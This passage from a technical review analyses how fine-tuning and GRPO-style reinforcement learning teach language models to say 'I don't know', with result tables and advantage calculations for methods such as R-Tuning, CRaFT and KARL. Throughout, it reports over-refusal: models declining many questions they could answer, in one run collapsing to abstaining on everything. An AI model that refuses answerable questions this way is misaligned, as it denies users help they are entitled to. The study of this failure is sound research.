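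The labels also have to come from the model that will train on them. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on labels made by probing a different model, Baichuan2-7B, its correct answers fell to 8.9%, from 28.6% with its own labels. It declined 36.4% of the test questions despite knowing the answers. But the Baichuan labels also included more refusals, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mismatched knowledge from that of a higher q.

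### Labels that go stale

The labels record what the model could do before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can do. Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict. To measure it, they briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly with high certainty, then probed it again. The model improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had given the right option less than 50% probability.

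That figure overstates how many labels became wrong, because it counts any increase, including one from 10% to 11%. In similar tests on TriviaQA, only 12 to 23% of the weak questions improved, though the measure was the number of correct answers out of ten, which would miss small changes.

The ParaRel results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on relabeled data can greatly limit how many questions a model answers correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on test questions from 38% to 64%, but the model trained on relabeled data still answered only 38% of all the questions correctly. Some of the 26-point gain may have come from learning the expected answer format rather than new facts.

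Stale labels can distort the evaluation too. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides its test questions into known and unknown according to the initial model's answers, so a question that the model has since learned to answer still counts as one it should decline.

### The size of the overshoot

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two models with R-Tuning on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and also tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions not used for training. The "prompted" rows give results for the original models when told to abstain if uncertain.

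| Model | Test | Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | Prompted | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | Prompted | 81.7% | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | R-Tuning | 10.3% | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | Prompted | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
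| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | R-Tuning | 9.3% | 87.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | Prompted | 88.0% | 0.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | R-Tuning | 52.6% | 45.0% | 2.4% |

On Natural Questions, the extra abstentions are easy to justify at λ = 1. R-Tuning reduced Llama's correct answers by 13.9 points and its errors by 36.9 points, so the original model was right on only about 27% of the questions that the tuned model stopped answering. For Qwen, the share was about 25%. Both models' average scores rose from below zero to about +0.06.

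On ARC-Challenge, the original models had correctly answered about 80% of the questions they declined after fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels, and Llama's average score at λ = 1 fell from 0.64 to 0.08. Declining those questions as a group would raise the average score only if λ were above 4. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the unmodified answers instead, it still got 77.6% of ARC-Challenge right, so most of the drop came from the "I don't know" labels.

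Gao and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning makes models memorize patterns of refusal instead of learning when to refuse. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it directly. Llama abstained more on ARC-Challenge than on Natural Questions and Qwen did the reverse, so a developer could not have predicted the outcome from the training domain. Gao and colleagues also used R-Tuning as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning also failed to transfer abstention to new domains.

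### Reinforcement learning after the examples

If supervised fine-tuning only has to teach a model that it can abstain, later training could correct excess abstention. Cheng and colleagues tried this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on half of the relabeled data, then built pairs from the other half. They marked the correct answer as better than "I don't know" when the model knew the answer, and "I don't know" as better than the model's wrong answer when it didn't.

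Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised correct answers from 28.6% after relabeling to 39.3%, while refusals of unknown questions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm used here with a separately trained reward model, reached 35.9% correct. Prompting the original model to admit ignorance gave 37.4% correct answers and 29.6% refusals of unknown questions. DPO therefore recovered the correct answers lost to relabeling and still refused more unknown questions than the prompted model did.

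Jha and colleagues had less success with GRPO. They first fine-tuned Granite on data that either relabeled the questions it had missed, as in R-Tuning, or replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Random labels contain no information about what the model knows, so they can only teach it that abstaining is possible. After fine-tuning, Granite responded "I don't know" about 60% of the time with the R-Tuning labels and about 30% with the random ones.

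They then trained both versions on MATH at r_abs = −0.5. The version that started from random labels ended at 35% correct, 26% wrong and 39% abstained. The R-Tuning version got fewer right (21.3%) and more wrong (33.7%), and abstained on 44.4%. Under the training rewards, the two versions averaged about −0.11 and −0.35, respectively. The untrained model would have averaged −0.08, higher than either.

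Jha and colleagues say that the R-Tuning version could not recover from the large share of "I don't know" responses. Their results at other abstention rewards suggest a more specific explanation:

| r_abs | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 2.5% | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| −0.80 | 10% | 32.4% | 60.0% | 7.6% |
| −0.60 | 20% | 25.2% | 48.8% | 26.0% |
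| −0.50 | 25% | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |

The run at −0.95 works as a rough forced-answer test, because abstaining there is penalized almost as heavily as an error. The model answered nearly everything but got only 25% right, compared with 46 to 50% before any training. It had apparently lost much of its ability to solve the problems, as well as its tendency to attempt them.

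That loss widens the range of abstention rewards for which declining everything scores higher than answering everything. A model that is right 25% of the time averages −0.5 if it answers everything, so declining everything scores higher whenever r_abs is above −0.5. For the untrained model, which was right 46% of the time, the threshold is −0.08. Reinforcement learning may therefore have pushed the damaged model toward abstaining before it could relearn how to solve the problems. If so, much of the abstention was a reasonable response to the model's reduced ability, and the real failure was in the earlier fine-tuning.

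The same preparation had almost the opposite result on MedMCQA. After reinforcement learning, the R-Tuning version abstained on only 4 to 8% of questions at every abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.1, and got 46 to 48% right. At r_abs = 0.1 it should have abstained more, since declining every question would have scored 0.10 and the model averaged about −0.03. The version prepared with random labels did respond to the reward: its abstention rate rose from 3% at −0.5 to 73% at 0. The claim that the model could not recover therefore fits only the MATH runs. These runs used a small test set and a single model, so it is hard to say why the results differ between the two datasets.

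Jha and colleagues suggest limiting "I don't know" to 20–30% of the relabeled examples, or 10–20% if the labels are random. They did not test these limits, but the group calculation supports the idea. A model that abstains 10% of the time would still abstain at least once in 57% of groups of eight.

### Attempts to reduce the overshoot

Zhu and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of conflict with a method called CRaFT. It drops weak questions that improve during the brief fine-tuning run, then relabels only those of the remaining weak questions on which the model is least certain. Their score for comparing methods works out to

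(share correct) − λ · (share wrong)

where λ is the original model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, this ratio is about 2, and CRaFT raised the score from 20.4 with plain relabeling to 34.0.

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal, but the model abstained more often with it than with plain relabeling. On MMLU, wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6%, but correct answers also fell from 63.9% to 53.3%. Plain relabeling had produced correct answers to about 47% of the extra questions on which the model abstained, so CRaFT improves the score only when the wrong-answer penalty λ is above about 0.9. Across two models and four datasets, CRaFT produced fewer correct answers than plain relabeling in seven of eight comparisons. These results are evidence that CRaFT improves the choice of when to abstain at moderate penalties, but it would be of little use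 to a developer who wants the model to answer more questions.

Other methods also change how the developer chooses examples. *GRAIT* (2025) selects and weights refusal examples using gradients, which measure how each example would change the model. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds training data from the model's internal beliefs instead of relying only on whether its answers were correct.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) combines supervised examples with verifiable-reward training on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a question can't be answered, the model must decline and then explain what information is missing or ask for it. In an outside test, *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that this model answered 44.9% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 49.1% for the model it started from. Trust-Align, which teaches models to abstain when retrieved documents don't contain the answer, lowered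 accuracy much more, from 49.1% to 22.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

*DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning for abstention moves a model along the existing tradeoff between answering and declining without improving the tradeoff. The original models had correctly answered 43% and 52% of the answerable questions that their Trust-Align versions declined, which is close to break-even at λ = 1. Some of the loss reflects a difference in goals, because the test counted answers from the model's own knowledge as correct, while Trust-Align had trained the models to ignore that knowledge.

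*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found fewer side effects. Supervised fine-tuning and a related preference method raised refusal rates to between 84 and 95% in one test condition. The study detected no false refusals on a set of harmless control questions and no change in accuracy on a general benchmark, within the precision of its tests. One possible reason is that a model can detect missing evidence from the image, whereas R-Tuning requires it to recognize gaps in its own knowledge.

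## How early updates reward abstaining

On a hard question, most responses in a GRPO group are wrong, so an occasional "I don't know" scores well by comparison even though its reward is 0.

### One abstention among seven wrong answers

Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question, of which seven are wrong and earn −λ each, and one is an abstention and earns 0. The mean reward is −7λ/8. The abstention is 7λ/8 above the mean and each wrong answer is λ/8 below it, so the standard deviation is

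σ = √[((7λ/8)² + 7 · (λ/8)²) / 8] = √7 · λ/8

and the abstention's advantage is

(7λ/8) / (√7 · λ/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

Each wrong answer gets −1/√7, or about −0.38. The penalty λ cancels, so the update is the same whether a wrong answer costs 1 point or 9. (Software that computes the standard deviation with a denominator of seven instead of eight gives 2.47, and λ cancels there too.)

Under a binary reward, all eight responses would score 0 and the group would have no effect. Any penalty for wrong answers makes the same group push the model strongly toward abstaining. Gao and colleagues point out that abstaining gets a positive advantage in such a group whenever its reward is higher than that of a wrong answer. With rewards of −0.95 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the lone abstention would still get an advantage of √7.

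The cancellation occurs in any group that contains only two different rewards. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, as these calculated advantages show:

| Group of eight | λ = 1: correct / abstention / wrong | λ = 9: correct / abstention / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | n/a / +2.65 / −0.38 | n/a / +2.65 / −0.38 |
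| 4 wrong, 4 abstentions | n/a / +1.00 / −1.00 | n/a / +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 6 wrong | +2.33 / +0.90 / −0.54 | +1.85 / +1.61 / −0.58 |
| 4 correct, 1 abstention, 3 wrong | +0.94 / −0.13 / −1.21 | +0.81 / +0.60 / −1.29 |
| 7 abstentions, 1 correct | +2.65 / −0.38 / n/a | +2.65 / −0.38 / n/a |
| 7 abstentions, 1 wrong | n/a / +0.38 / −2.65 | n/a / +0.38 / −2.65 |

An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is below zero. With four correct answers and three wrong ones, the update discourages abstaining at λ = 1 and encourages it at λ = 9. This is the intended behavior, since 57% of the attempted answers are correct and the break-even values are 50% and 90%. With one correct answer and six wrong ones, however, the update at λ = 9 reinforces the correct answer only slightly more than the abstention.

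Changing the abstention reward also changes the advantage of correct answers, because it shifts the group's mean and standard deviation. In a group with one correct answer, four abstentions and three wrong answers at λ = 1, raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 lowers the correct answer's advantage from 1.89 to 1.26. *TIAR* (2026) tested a reward that paid more for abstaining on hard questions and found a small effect of this kind. After 20 training steps, accuracy was 66.31%, compared with 67.07% under the fixed +1/0/−1 reward, while a combined measure of how precisely and how completely the model abstained was nearly the same (72.60 versus 72.45).

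### The KARL pilot study

In a pilot study of how often each kind of group occurs, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They excluded groups with only one kind of response, which have no effect, and groups with only correct and wrong answers, which contain no abstention to reinforce or discourage. Among the remaining groups, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common.

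Gao and colleagues also trained Llama on Natural Questions with two different rewards, using batches of 128. Under the binary reward, abstentions soon fell to zero and the share of correct answers rose steadily. Under the +1/0/−1 reward, abstentions rose rapidly from the start and the share of correct answers fell. They call this an "abstention trap", in which the model learns to abstain before it has explored the correct answers it could give.

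The group counts explain why abstention rises first, but they don't show that the abstentions are mistakes. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will get seven attempts in a row wrong only about 8% of the time. Most groups without a correct answer therefore come from questions the model rarely gets right, where abstaining is the better choice at λ = 1. Over-abstention occurs only if abstaining spreads to questions the model can solve. The counts also leave out groups that contain both correct and wrong answers but no abstentions. These groups reinforce correct answers, so the counts don't show whether the total push toward abstaining is stronger than the total push toward answering correctly.

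Batch size affected how far the model shifted toward abstaining. Gao and colleagues repeated the training with batches of 64, 128 and 256. Under the +1/0/−1 reward, the share of correct answers dropped early at all three sizes, and at 64 the model quickly reached 100% abstention. Every response then earned 0, so every advantage was zero and the reward could no longer change the model.

Gao and colleagues did not isolate the reason for the difference. Smaller batches give noisier updates and more of them. If the batch size counts questions, one pass through the 19,200 training questions takes 300 updates at a batch size of 64 and 75 at 256, with the same learning rate. They also don't report repeated runs at each size, so the result shows that a collapse can happen under ordinary settings but doesn't establish a safe batch size.

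Their main experiments, which included a search over the same three batch sizes, show that the early rise in abstention need not end in silence. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Model | Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Mean score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.23 |
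| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1/0/−1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 0.07 |

The totals imply that the binary-reward models had been right on only about 40% (Llama) and 30% (Qwen) of the questions that the penalized models declined. Declining them as a group was therefore correct at λ = 1, even though the drop in correct answers looks severe. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the same calculation for Llama gives 58%, which is mild over-abstention. The term "trap" therefore describes the run at a batch size of 64 well, but the finished models less well.

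### When nearly every response is an abstention

Che and colleagues analyzed the opposite case, in which the model abstains so often that a group contains at most one answer. Call that answer's reward r, which is +1 if it is correct and −λ if it is wrong. The other seven responses earn 0, so the mean is r/8 and the standard deviation is √7 · |r|/8. The lone answer's advantage is therefore

(7r/8) / (√7 · |r|/8) = +√7 if r is positive, −√7 if r is negative

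Only the sign of the reward is left. If the model has a probability q of being right, the answer's average advantage is

q · √7 − (1 − q) · √7 = (2q − 1) · √7

which is zero at q = 1/2. Whatever penalty the developer chose, the update treats it as a penalty of 1, and the break-even confidence moves to 50%.

At λ = 4.5, the designed break-even confidence is 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. The table compares an answer's average reward with its average advantage.

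| Chance of being right | Average reward at λ = 4.5 | Average advantage of a lone answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.85 | −1.06 |
| 60% | −1.20 | +0.53 |
| 70% | −0.65 | +1.06 |
| 90% | +0.45 | +2.12 |

When an answer has between a 50% and 82% chance of being right, training encourages it even though it loses points on average, which leads to the extra guessing that the penalty was supposed to prevent. With a penalty below 1, the error is over-abstention instead. Jha and colleagues' reward of −0.5 for abstaining puts the break-even confidence at 25%, but a model that had almost stopped answering would receive updates that discourage answers with a 40% chance of being right. At λ = 1 the designed and effective values are the same. Che and colleagues give this as one reason why *TruthRL* and *TIAR*, which both use λ = 1, don't conflict with their theory.

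The change occurs when the model answers less than about one time in G, where G is the group size, or about 12% of the time for groups of eight. Above this rate, groups usually contain several answers, and in large groups the average update pushes in the direction the designer intended. For a question in the 50–82% band, updates therefore favor abstaining when answers are common and answering when they are rare. If the answer rate for each question could change independently, it would settle around 1/G, at a level determined by the group size instead of the penalty.

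This also explains how abstention could depend so strongly on the payoffs in Jha and colleagues' GRPO experiments. A model that still gives a mixture of responses produces groups that contain all three kinds of response, and the penalty keeps some of its effect in those groups.

A model that almost always abstains keeps doing so because it gives too few answers to learn from, not because of normalization. On a question with a 90% chance of success, the few answers that the model still gives are strongly reinforced on average. But at an answer rate of 0.1%, about 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions and have no effect.

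### Tests of the erased penalty

Che and colleagues first checked the algebra behind the formula, without using a language model, by calculating the average update over every possible group outcome. For penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9, the results matched (2q − 1) · √(G − 1) to three decimal places.

They then ran a test with real questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They kept Qwen2.5-1.5B fixed and trained only a four-parameter component that decided whether to answer or abstain. Its input was the model's preference between the two options, and the rewards came from answers they had already graded. They varied the answer rate from 0.001% to 10% and used groups of 64 and 256, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

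| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by which the changeover rate falls when groups grow from 64 to 256 | about 4 | 3.79 |
| Exponent linking the push on the component to the answer rate, above the changeover, with division by σ | 0.5 | 0.507 |
| The same exponent with only the mean subtracted | 1 | 0.951 |

Below the changeover, the size of the penalty made no difference beyond the preset tolerance at any answer rate tested. This is good evidence that the arithmetic holds for real accuracy data. But the language model did not change, and the groups were much larger than the eight responses that Gao and colleagues used.

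*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) provides independent support from a different reward design, where each prompt sets a confidence target for answering. With division by the standard deviation, the abstention rates for different targets nearly overlapped during training. One setting of another coefficient in the reward also made them overlap, so division was not the only possible cause.

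### Larger groups and resampling

A larger group delays the loss of the penalty because it is more likely to contain several answers. With 64 responses instead of 8, the changeover comes at an answer rate of about 1.6% rather than 12%. But a group of 64 also requires eight times as much sampling and gives a lone abstention among wrong answers a larger advantage, √63 or about 7.9.

Small groups carry a different risk because they more often contain no correct answer. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, this happens in 24% of groups of four but only 6% of groups of eight. It matters most for rewards that depend on whether the group contains a correct answer, such as the one Gao and colleagues propose. With their reward, the model abstained on 56.8% of questions when trained with groups of four and 40.6% with groups of eight. Groups of sixteen did not reduce abstention further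 (42.2%).

Another common response to uniform groups is to discard them and sample new questions until the batch contains only groups with different rewards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this. For a model that answers with probability p, the chance that a group contains both answers and abstentions is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for the probability that a group contains both successes and failures, and notes that it is close to G · p when p is small. At an answer rate of 0.1% and with groups of eight, this probability is about 0.8%, so filling one place in the batch takes about 125 groups, or 1,000 responses.

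Discarding uniform groups ensures that every update contains useful groups, but Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the expected effect of the reward per response sampled. Without the filter, the same 1,000 responses would also have contained about one useful group, and the other 124 groups would have contributed zero. The filter puts the useful groups into fewer, larger updates. It doesn't change whether those groups favor answering or abstaining, so a model that is moving toward abstaining gets there in fewer updates but after about the same amount of sampling.

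The proof covers only filters that remove groups with no effect. A filter that removes some informative groups, or a curriculum that changes which questions the model sees, can alter the direction of training. Some developers add a KL anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Resampling weakens it relative to the reward, because the anchor acts once per update. Developers limit how many times they try to fill a batch, so training stalls once answers become too rare.

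Che and colleagues could not test this result on the real questions because their model's initial answer probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so uniform groups used up the resampling limit from the first step. The result rests on the proof and on calculations in which the two methods agreed to six significant figures.

### Subtracting the mean without dividing

Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so a lone answer among seven abstentions gets an advantage of +7/8 if it is correct and −7λ/8 if it is wrong. The expected advantage is then zero at q = λ/(1+λ), which restores the intended break-even confidence.

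Removing the division by σ also makes the advantage depend on the full size of the penalty. In the group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is 0.875 at λ = 1 and 7.875 at λ = 9. Che and colleagues calculated the push toward abstaining for questions with a 30% chance of success. As λ rises from 1 to 50, the push roughly doubles with the division (in groups of 256, at an answer rate of 5%) and grows about 87-fold without it. A developer who removes the division while using a high penalty may therefore need to lower the learning rate.

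At low penalties, dividing by σ strengthens the first push toward abstaining. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows why for rewards with two values. In large groups, subtracting the mean alone raises the success rate p, while also dividing by σ raises 2 · arcsin(√p), which gives extra weight to improvements where success is very rare or nearly certain. On a question that the model gets wrong whenever it answers, abstaining is the better of the two outcomes, so the first rare abstentions get the extra weight. If the model abstains on such a question 1% of the time, then in groups of eight and at the same learning rate, dividing by σ makes the average push toward abstaining about three times as large at a penalty of λ = 1, but about a third as large at λ = 9.

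Removing the division doesn't prevent a collapse. Che and colleagues' full model stopped answering easy questions in runs that used a method that subtracts a mean without dividing, so the erased penalty can't have caused that collapse.

The evidence on the side effects of removing the division is mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, removing it neither consistently improved nor harmed the model's ability to answer. *GDPO* (2026) tested a different task, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to call software tools and earned separate rewards for correctness and format. Without the division, average accuracy was about the same (29.3% against 30.2%), but the share of correctly formatted responses fell from 76.3% to 0%, averaged over five runs. A developer whose abstention reward also includes format rules should check both accuracy and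 formatting after removing the division.

### When every response is an answer

The disincentive to answer can also vanish at the other extreme, before the model has started to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) uses a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The break-even confidence is τ, and the scheme is equivalent to a wrong-answer penalty of λ = τ/(1−τ). It is the same as giving 1 for a correct answer and subtracting τ for every attempt.

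If all eight responses are answers, the same amount is deducted from each reward, and subtracting the mean cancels it. Suppose three are correct and five are wrong. Terven and colleagues compare each response with the average of the other seven, so a correct answer has an advantage of 5/7 and a wrong one has −3/7, whether τ is 0.60 or 0.90. So a model that never abstains gets no information about how heavily errors are penalized, even without division by σ.

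The experiments tested several training choices on Qwen3-14B with 504 TriviaQA questions, no earlier training on examples of abstention and no division by σ. Each of four setups ran three times with different random seeds. The table gives average results on 2,000 other questions at two confidence thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85. The score is the average reward at those thresholds.

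| Setup | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 57.1% | −0.141 |
| A: groups of four, one threshold per question | 27.5% | 71.3% | −0.009 |
| B: groups of eight, one threshold per question | 31.0% | 74.3% | −0.001 |
| C: groups of eight, three thresholds per question | 27.6% | 77.9% | +0.009 |
| D: as C, but with the cost in the reward fixed at 0.75 | 46.3% | 69.0% | −0.027 |

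All four setups scored far above the untrained model, and none collapsed. But only setup C averaged above 0, the score a model would get by always abstaining.

Three seeds were too few to tell whether the changes in setup helped or made no difference. Groups of eight beat groups of four by 0.008, but the 99% interval ran from −0.023 to +0.034, and the smaller groups did better in one of the seeds. Training each question at three thresholds added 0.010, with an interval from −0.025 to +0.057. Letting the reward follow the stated threshold added 0.036, with an interval from −0.022 to +0.084.

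The models also responded weakly to the threshold in the prompt. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points in setup C and by 2.2 points in setup D, even though the reward in D never depended on the threshold. The cancellation could contribute to this weak response, but Terven and colleagues did not measure how many training groups contained only answers. They also graded by exact match, which can make abstaining look better than it is.

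## Abstention rewards that adapt to the model's ability

A fixed abstention reward gives the model the same credit for "I don't know" whether it would have answered correctly nine times in ten or never. Even a small fixed reward can make a model abstain too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies agents that search for information, a constant reward of 0.05 for refusing led an agent to refuse 99.9% of questions when reinforcement learning started from scratch.

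An alternative is to reward abstaining only on questions where the model's own attempts fail. GRPO already samples several responses to each question, and these can be used to estimate what the model can answer. Training renews the estimate at every update, which avoids the stale labels that Wei and colleagues blamed for the failure of their more elaborate reward.

### KARL's rule

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, checks whether any response in the group is correct and sets the rewards accordingly:

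| Group | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct answer | n/a | +1 | −1 |

KARL's rule and the fixed +1/0/−1 reward produce identical updates for groups of wrong answers and abstentions, because reward sizes cancel when a group has only two different rewards. They differ only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the fixed reward gives the abstention an advantage of +0.90, while KARL's rule gives it −0.38, the same as a wrong answer.

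With this rule alone, training therefore still pushes the model toward abstaining early on. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with only this rule, the model answered 36.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%, close to its results under the fixed reward.

### Why KARL has two stages

To weaken the early push toward abstention, Gao and colleagues first use a binary reward for half of the training questions and KARL's rule for the rest. The binary reward doesn't reinforce abstentions in groups without a correct answer. Halfway through training, they switch every question to KARL's rule, which then rewards abstaining on questions that the model still gets wrong every time.

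They varied the share of questions with a binary reward in the first stage:

| Binary share | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Mean score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 0.22 |
| 25% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.26 |
| 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% | 0.26 |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% | 0.11 |

With a share of 100%, abstention disappears permanently. The binary reward only discourages abstaining, so by the second stage the model no longer samples any abstentions, and none can earn the +1. The second stage draws about 77,000 responses, so a model that abstained once in a million responses would most likely never abstain during that stage.

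The intermediate rows are harder to interpret because the model at 75% abstains more than the one at 25%, the opposite of what we'd expect if more binary reward simply encouraged more answering. Gao and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of these differences may be noise. The timing of the switch had a clearer effect. Moving it from a quarter of the way through training to three quarters raised correct answers from 40.6% to 43.9% and wrong answers from 18.5% to 24.0%. Leaving out the second stage gave 50.6% correct and 31.4% wrong.

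The training questions also have to be hard enough. When Llama was trained with the full method on questions it initially got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. At that initial success rate, all eight attempts in a group fail about once in 100 million groups, so the rule almost never rewards an abstention. A set with about 10% initial accuracy worked as well as the standard one.

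### KARL against the fixed reward

Gao and colleagues trained two models on Natural Questions and also tested them on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). The table gives the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The last column gives a rough estimate, calculated from the totals, of how often the KARL model's additional answers were right.

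| Model and test | Fixed +1/0/−1 | KARL | Accuracy of the additional answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5% | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7% | 60% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3% | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6% | 74% |
| Llama, BioASQ | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0% | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5% | 77% |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0% | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9% | 90% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1% | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2% | 43% |
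| Qwen, TriviaQA | 39.2 / 52.2 / 8.6% | 51.7 / 30.9 / 17.4% | 59% |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 25.2 / 67.8 / 7.0% | 43.0 / 35.2 / 21.8% | 55% |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2% | 87.2 / 2.3 / 10.5% | 61% |

At λ = 1, the penalty that the fixed reward uses, the additional answers raised the average score in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen on Natural Questions, where only 43% of them were correct and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. At λ = 3, the additional answers would have raised the average score only for Llama on BioASQ and ARC-Challenge.

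KARL's largest gains over the fixed reward came outside the training domain. Compared with the original models told to abstain if uncertain, the fixed reward lowered correct answers on BioASQ by 16.8 points for Llama and 18.0 for Qwen, while KARL raised them by 1.9 for Llama and lowered them by 0.2 for Qwen. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the fixed reward lowered correct answers by 10.9 points for Llama and 6.0 for Qwen, while KARL lowered them by 1.8 for Llama and raised them by 0.3 for Qwen.

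Some of this advantage may come from greater ability rather than better decisions about when to abstain. Training on a binary reward alone raised Llama's accuracy on BioASQ from 55.8% to 66.0%, and KARL's first stage includes such training. Testing both finished models with abstention disallowed would separate the two effects, but Gao and colleagues report no such test.

They rank the methods by a reliability score, which simplifies to

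(share correct) + (share abstained) × (1 − share abstained)

Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises this score while the model abstains on less than half of the questions and lowers it after that, however hard the question was. The formula doesn't correspond to any fixed λ. With Qwen on Natural Questions, it gives KARL a large lead (51.3 against 26.0), although the fixed reward does better there at λ = 1. Gao and colleagues say that KARL has the highest reliability score on every dataset and model, but their results show the fixed reward ahead with Qwen on ARC-Challenge (91.1 against 89.4).

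### The cost of one lucky answer

Suppose the model gets a question right on 10% of its attempts. Eight attempts will include at least one correct answer with probability

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

KARL's rule then classifies the question as solvable and scores any abstention −1, even though the next guess has a 90% chance of being wrong and an expected score of −0.8 at λ = 1.

The size of the updates partly offsets this. If one response is an abstention and the other seven are attempts, all seven attempts have a 48% chance of failing together, and the abstention then gets +2.65. Otherwise it usually gets between −0.38 and −0.77. The average is about +1.03, so training still favors abstaining on this question.

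For a model that rarely abstains, KARL's rule discourages abstaining when the chance of success is above about 22%, even though abstaining is the better choice below 50% at λ = 1. The 22% threshold rises to about 33% with groups of four attempts and falls to about 14% with groups of sixteen, because a larger group is more likely to include a lucky correct answer. These thresholds fit the drop in abstention that Gao and colleagues found between groups of four and eight, but not the lack of a further drop at sixteen.

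The tipping point also depends on how often the model already answers. It returns to 50% when a group contains seven abstentions and one attempt. On a question with a 30% chance of success, the average update favors answering if at least three of the eight responses are attempts, and abstaining if only one or two are. The model will therefore tend to keep answering or abstaining on such a question as it did before, so the first stage has a lasting influence.

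*REIN* (2026) uses a similar test, which counts abstaining on a question as an error if even one answer to it is verified. It cautions that this boundary depends on the current model, the group size and the sampling settings, and doesn't establish whether the model has the relevant knowledge.

### Paying by success rate

Instead of asking whether any attempt succeeded, *TIAR* uses the proportion that did. If a group contains n_c correct and n_w wrong answers, the success rate among attempts is

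p̂ = n_c / (n_c + n_w)

At payoffs of +1 and −1, abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂. The difference is the proposed abstention reward:

(1 − p̂) − p̂ = 1 − 2p̂

This is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

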